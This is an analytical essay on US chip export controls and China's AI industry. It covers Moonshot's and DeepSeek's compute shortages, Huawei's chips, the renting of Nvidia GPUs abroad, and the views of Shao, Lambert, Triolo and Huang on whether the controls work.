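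Moonshot's later conduct supports Lambert's view. Huxiu describes K3 as a heavy bet on the scale of pre-training, a change from Moonshot's earlier reliance on reinforcement learning and distillation (training on another model's outputs). *Part 1* describes Moonshot as leaving more of the foundational work to DeepSeek. Shao is probably right that labs avoid some experiments by studying one another's methods. But the term "mega-lab" suggests much more than that, and the labs still duplicate some of their most expensive work.

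### Huawei chips and the gap with American models

Lambert told Shao that every lab with many users had managed to run inference on Huawei's chips. Some labs with few users said they bought the chips because they were told to, then left them unused. Lambert did not believe that anyone had trained a large model on them. Shao defended the argument of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Chinese companies will turn to domestic chips if they cannot buy Nvidia's. Lambert replied that these companies are so short of compute that they would buy both. Shao objected that developers are reluctant to move to CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips.

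Shao also asked whether the gap with American models could widen to one or two years. Lambert put the gap at six to nine months on benchmarks and expected it to grow, because a lab has to serve a model as well as train it. In his example, a Chinese company releases a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and can barely offer it to customers. Shao agreed that the gap would probably widen in the coming months.

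Shao also attributed the gap to money. A researcher in Beijing had told her that American laboratories pay tens of millions of dollars for exclusive use of specialised training data. Chinese laboratories wait two or three months for the exclusive period to end and buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price.

The gap on benchmarks does not seem to have widened. *DeepSeek-V4* put V4-Pro three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. Huxiu reported in August that K3's scores were close to the frontier, and DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on standard agent benchmarks but still trails on expert scientific tasks.

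But Lambert was right that large models are hard to serve. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reports that by 20 July Moonshot had suspended new subscriptions to K3 because demand exceeded its compute. Better engineering is not enough to solve this problem, since even DeepSeek had the same trouble in spring. It acknowledged that it lacked the chips to offer V4-Pro to most customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

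### Renting Nvidia chips

Moonshot has searched widely for more compute. In July 2026, Semafor, citing The Information, reported that Moonshot had combined capacity from several cloud companies to develop K3 and wanted more advanced Nvidia chips for its next model. By November it was looking in Europe, where it could still rent them legally, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

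Some banned chips may be available inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers in China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server holds the usual eight chips, the deal would cover 256 chips, with about the same rated processing power as 1,800 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. That would be useful for experiments or for serving some users, but far too little to train a model like K3 in a reasonable time.

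The large technology companies rent compute on a much larger scale. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 processors from Oracle in Southeast Asia, and that ByteDance and Alibaba were seeking similar deals. The article is a rewritten summary with at least one obvious date error, so the figure should be treated with caution. However, Lambert also told Shao that ByteDance and Alibaba had long used Nvidia chips abroad, which he expected to help them keep up for longer than the start-ups. Shao doubted that MiniMax and Zhipu could compete on those terms, especially Zhipu, which is on the US Entity List. Lambert thought the start-ups could last another year if they pooled their compute, but did not expect them to.

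The American licensing rule of November 2026 threatens the larger foreign deals. DeepSeek and Zhipu are building their own data centres, which will draw around a gigawatt of power, according to Huxiu. The two labs will need chips and money for these centres. Huxiu puts the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic.

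The shortage is partly financial. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, forecasts that Chinese capital spending on AI will double that year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), but puts the whole build-out at only 15–20% of the American level. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

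## Does Shao think the export controls are working?

Shao does not seem to have given a plain yes or no. She thinks the controls restrict Nvidia's business in China, but also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to build a parallel stack of chips, software, models and cloud services that does not depend on American suppliers. She adds that someone can accept this and still consider the controls necessary for national security.

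### What Shao has written and said

Shao gives her fullest answer in *Part 2*, the AI Proem article on what DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia. She writes that V4 makes Jensen Huang's case against the controls look "more rational". Her reason is that she expects a learning loop to start when Chinese laboratories adapt their models to Huawei's chips.

This is a claim about a side effect. Shao says only that the two beliefs do not contradict each other. She does not try to settle whether the side effect harms the US more than keeping its best chips out of China helps it, which depends partly on how dangerous a better-equipped China would be.

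Shao (2024) had earlier taken a similar view in *The U.S. leads on chips, but China has an underrated advantage*, calling the US "miles ahead" in chips but arguing that China could build data centres and power supplies faster. American developers were waiting up to four years for transformers and generators, while China was adding more than 200 gigawatts of renewable capacity a year, against 40 in the US. She thought this advantage might not make up for China's weak chips, but that China could catch up quickly if it learned to make better ones. On this view, chips are the main thing holding China back, as supporters of the controls also believe.

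In April 2025, Shao wrote in notes accompanying AI Proem's *The Big Technology Podcast* that China had been building a parallel supply chain since trade tensions began in 2018. She expected China to become more self-sufficient "out of necessity". The notes are mainly about tariffs. Shao thought it made strategic sense for the US to bring sensitive manufacturing home, but she thought tariffs on everything could backfire. In an interview for Analyse Asia's *The Truth About China's Generative AI Revolution Nobody Talks About*, she called the story of a US-China contest "unproductive".

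Shao comes closest to a verdict nearly an hour into her mid-2026 podcast episode with Paul Triolo. She tells him it feels "from our conversation" as though many export controls and protective measures are "not actually working" or not good for domestic industries. She says this while asking about the AI race, and the remark also covers the regulation of AI companies in both countries. It is weak evidence of her own opinion because she is mostly summing up what Triolo has just told her.

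Alvin Graylin, a fellow at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, is blunter in the newsletter than Shao is. Answering her questions in their *Virtual Fireside*, he says the American restrictions now cover so much that they are "a wall, not a fence". He would keep strict controls on biological, chemical and autonomous weapons, but thinks the wider ones have accelerated Chinese independence.

### Huang's argument about ecosystems

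Huang called the controls a "failure" in May 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Trying to ‘Best Serve’ Chinese Market Despite US Export Controls* (2025). eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that a year later Huang blamed the controls and told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei.

The version Shao discusses comes from Huang's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Huang argues that the US should care about which chips and software developers build on, as well as who has the best models. He says that while Chinese developers use CUDA, they work within an American ecosystem and American companies keep some influence over them. If the controls drive them away, he argues, they will create a second ecosystem in which American companies have no influence. Shao defended this argument in her conversation with Nathan Lambert.

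Most Chinese developers would probably rather stay with CUDA, but it is much less clear that Beijing would let them. It is also unclear how Washington would use the influence, because every threat to cut off supplies gives customers another reason to leave, as the H20 episode showed.

Huang has an obvious commercial interest, and has sometimes exaggerated how close China is. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, disputes Huang's claim that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. The estimates that put Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's computing power support McGuire. But Huang's argument about ecosystems can hold even if China isn't close yet, as long as Huawei's chips and software keep improving because Chinese companies have to use them.

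### Shao's question to Triolo

In the AI Proem episode with Triolo, Shao plays devil's advocate. She says some people might say the controls worked, because HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, lost access to some machinery and Chinese chips are probably not as good as the world's best. Triolo replies that it depends on what "work" means.

The US government's original notice, in October 2022, was about military and other dangerous uses. Triolo thinks the real purpose was to slow Chinese model development so that the US would reach some advanced level of AI first. He doubts the controls have slowed it much. He is sure they have limited China's ability to make chips as good as Nvidia's, but he also wants to consider the downsides.

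One drawback is stronger competition for American makers of chipmaking equipment. Triolo says that when the rules forced these companies to withdraw staff from Chinese factories, Japanese and Chinese competitors gained access to the machines and learned from them. He names three Chinese toolmakers, Naura, AMEC and Piotech, that now compete with American companies abroad. He also says that Naura and others have qualified to supply TSMC, Intel and Micron, but gives no details of any orders.

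The other major drawback Triolo describes is that China has retaliated by restricting exports of gallium, graphite, heavy rare earths and the magnets made from them. Chip factories depend on some of these materials. Yttrium, for example, lines the chambers where machines etch silicon, and rare-earth magnets control the plasma inside. Triolo thinks it would take ten years to replace China's production of samarium-cobalt magnets, which makes them a better choke point than anything the US controls in semiconductors.

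Triolo oversimplifies when he attributes all this retaliation to the chip controls. China's 2023 restrictions on gallium and graphite fit his account fairly well. But China restricted heavy rare earths in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and might have done so without any chip controls.

Triolo is also less hostile to the controls in writing. In the podcast he calls the whole concept of choke points a "really bad idea", but in *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* he argues that export controls remain an important tool. He wants clearer definitions and limits that change as the industry does.

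Shao endorses only part of this. She agrees that developers prefer CUDA and adds what she has heard herself. She then repeats Triolo's phrase "collateral damage" and his point that some Chinese industries grew because of the controls, but she does so to introduce a question about CANN. She does not take up the rare-earth argument or say that the controls do more harm than good. She does tell Triolo "I agree with you" near the end, after he argues for more cooperation with China on AI.

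### The case for keeping the controls

Supporters of the controls point out that laboratories need compute to run experiments, train larger models and serve users. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in one recent year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Better engineering can make up for some of the gap, but American laboratories can adopt efficient methods too, and they have far more chips to use them on.

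China's compute shortage is real enough that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for Kimi K3. American chips could relieve much of it. H200 sales up to the American cap would add about as much processing power in China as Huawei's entire output for 2026. McGuire argued for keeping the controls just after the Trump administration announced it would allow these sales.

Supporters also doubt that China would give anything up in return. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, argues in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that Xi Jinping's policy of technological self-reliance is older than the chip controls and not a response to them. According to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, Beijing planned to let a few important model developers buy the H200 while limiting imports and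 encouraging everyone else to use Chinese chips. That would be close to the worst outcome for Washington, because the chips would go to the laboratories competing most directly with American ones while Huawei would keep most of its protected market.

Shao's *Part 2* also has a lot about China's incentive to develop alternatives to Nvidia chips but very little about its ability to manufacture them. A shortage of Nvidia chips makes Chinese companies want alternatives, but the equipment controls make those alternatives much harder to manufacture. If the equipment controls hold, China could be limited to building a parallel stack on a small scale for years.

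FDD is most concerned about China's plans to use AI in its armed forces. For people who share this concern, even a temporary delay could be worth a large commercial loss.

Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, thinks the chips matter less than this. In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes Real Battleground*, he compares denying China chips to "a speed bump" and says China's main problems are now electricity, data centres, cooling and organisation. But in 2024 Shao considered electricity and fast construction China's strengths, and laboratories such as Moonshot are still searching several continents for Nvidia chips.

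### Has China's chipmaking slowed?

Part of the disagreement is about goals. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, argues that the US government has never settled what the controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure their success. The controls could slow Chinese chipmaking without slowing the development of Chinese AI models or giving the US lasting leverage.

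The controls have been most effective at holding back Chinese chipmaking. SMIC still has no extreme-ultraviolet machines, Huawei's best chips are well behind Nvidia's, and both McGuire and Epoch AI expect Nvidia's lead to grow in 2027. Even Triolo says that "of course it worked" in this respect.

The lead may not last. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. It reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. Ren had good reason to sound confident in front of Xi, and an overall figure could hide complete dependence on foreign suppliers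 for the hardest steps.

Huawei is also trying to get around the limits of SMIC's machines. Triolo says it plans to arrange circuits in three dimensions, which shortens the distance signals travel without making the features smaller. Huawei hopes to have a system comparable to a 1.5-nanometre process by 2030. Others in the industry have explored the same idea, and Triolo says it is too early to know when Huawei will be able to do this at scale.

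### Have Chinese models fallen behind?

The evidence on models is much less favourable to the controls. *DeepSeek-V4* estimated the gap at three to six months, but in April 2026 ChinaTalk's reviewers thought it felt larger. By the summer Triolo was talking about two or three months. He pointed to GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model that matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on some benchmarks.

The size of the gap depends on the benchmark, as Triolo acknowledges. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, from September, matched leading closed models on agent tasks but not on expert scientific tasks. In the exchange with Shao, Graylin cites government evaluations in which the strongest Chinese open model scored about half as high as the leading American model on cybersecurity.

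Shao seems to find the small gap puzzling. She tells Triolo that people ask her both why China is still behind when it has so much talent and some access to good chips, and how it keeps up with such old ones. She wonders whether American companies need to spend so much on the newest chips. Triolo answers that more compute still produces better models, but the software around a model also matters, and many customers don't need the best model.

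A small gap does not prove the controls failed, because there might have been no gap without them. Even Triolo, who doubts the controls slowed Chinese models much, says it is too early to be sure.

Benchmarks also measure how well a model answers, not how many people its maker can serve. A lab can train an excellent model and then lack the chips to offer it widely, which is roughly what happened to DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2026. The controls have probably limited the use of Chinese models more than their quality. But anyone can download the open-weight ones, so a foreign company with its own Nvidia chips can run them without Chinese compute.

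### Do the controls give the US lasting leverage?

Nvidia chips give the US little leverage over the Chinese government. Brookings reports that Beijing kept out first the H20 and then the H200 after Washington had agreed to their sale. Triolo said in mid-2026 that Beijing would probably let companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy perhaps 200,000 H200s. That would be less than a quarter of the American cap.

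Triolo says even willing Chinese buyers hesitate because they don't know what Washington will allow after the H200, whereas American companies can plan to upgrade to Blackwell chips and then to each later generation. Huawei has taken advantage of this uncertainty by publishing, for the first time, a plan for its own chips several years ahead.

The US has more leverage over individual Chinese laboratories. They still want Nvidia chips and rent them abroad when they can, so the November 2026 US rule on foreign data centres could hurt them. But it will also push them to avoid depending on rented American chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief in Washington that the US can "lock in" its lead through chip design, cloud services and research. China's control of rare earths makes locking in that lead even harder, because Beijing can now answer new restrictions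 with its own.

### Would China have built its own stack anyway?

China would almost certainly have built some of it anyway. Its government wanted self-reliance long before October 2022, and has often restricted foreign companies once Chinese ones could replace them. Huawei had spent about ten years building up HiSilicon before the US cut it off from TSMC. Triolo recalls that when he visited Huawei's headquarters in 2019, the company proudly showed him advanced designs for all its product lines. Chinese cloud companies would probably have designed AI chips as well, since Google and Amazon design their own despite having full access to Nvidia's.

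But wanting a domestic alternative doesn't ensure that people will use it. Triolo gives the example of Red Flag Linux, which its supporters promoted as China's replacement for Microsoft Windows. It wasn't very good and couldn't run Windows programs, and China went on using Windows. He says much the same happened with CANN between 2020 and 2023. Almost nobody used it, because Chinese AI companies could still use Nvidia chips. Senior people at Huawei told him they would never have spent the money to create HarmonyOS if they could have kept Android.

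In these cases government support was not enough while the better foreign product was available. Customers and developers turned to Huawei because the American restrictions left them no alternative. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, has said he is grateful for the pressure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*. Xu has an interest in saying so, because it makes the controls look futile and Huawei look resilient, but the history of CANN supports him.

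Most outside analysts also think the controls sped up China's existing push for self-reliance. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that they accelerated a long-standing drive and made only limited progress towards their goals. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says they "turbocharged" the push. It adds that the Trump administration's hope of keeping China dependent on American AI technology no longer fits Beijing's plans. None of this gives a reliable estimate of how many years China gained.

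Shao's claim about a stronger incentive fits this history, and because she starts in 2018, it accounts for the earlier tariffs and the restrictions on Huawei. Huang's argument is harder to apply now than it would have been in 2022, when Chinese companies were buying Nvidia chips freely and Beijing was not stopping them. If Washington lifted the controls today, Chinese laboratories would gain compute, but Beijing would still want to protect Huawei and would have good reason to expect the next American government to change the rules again.
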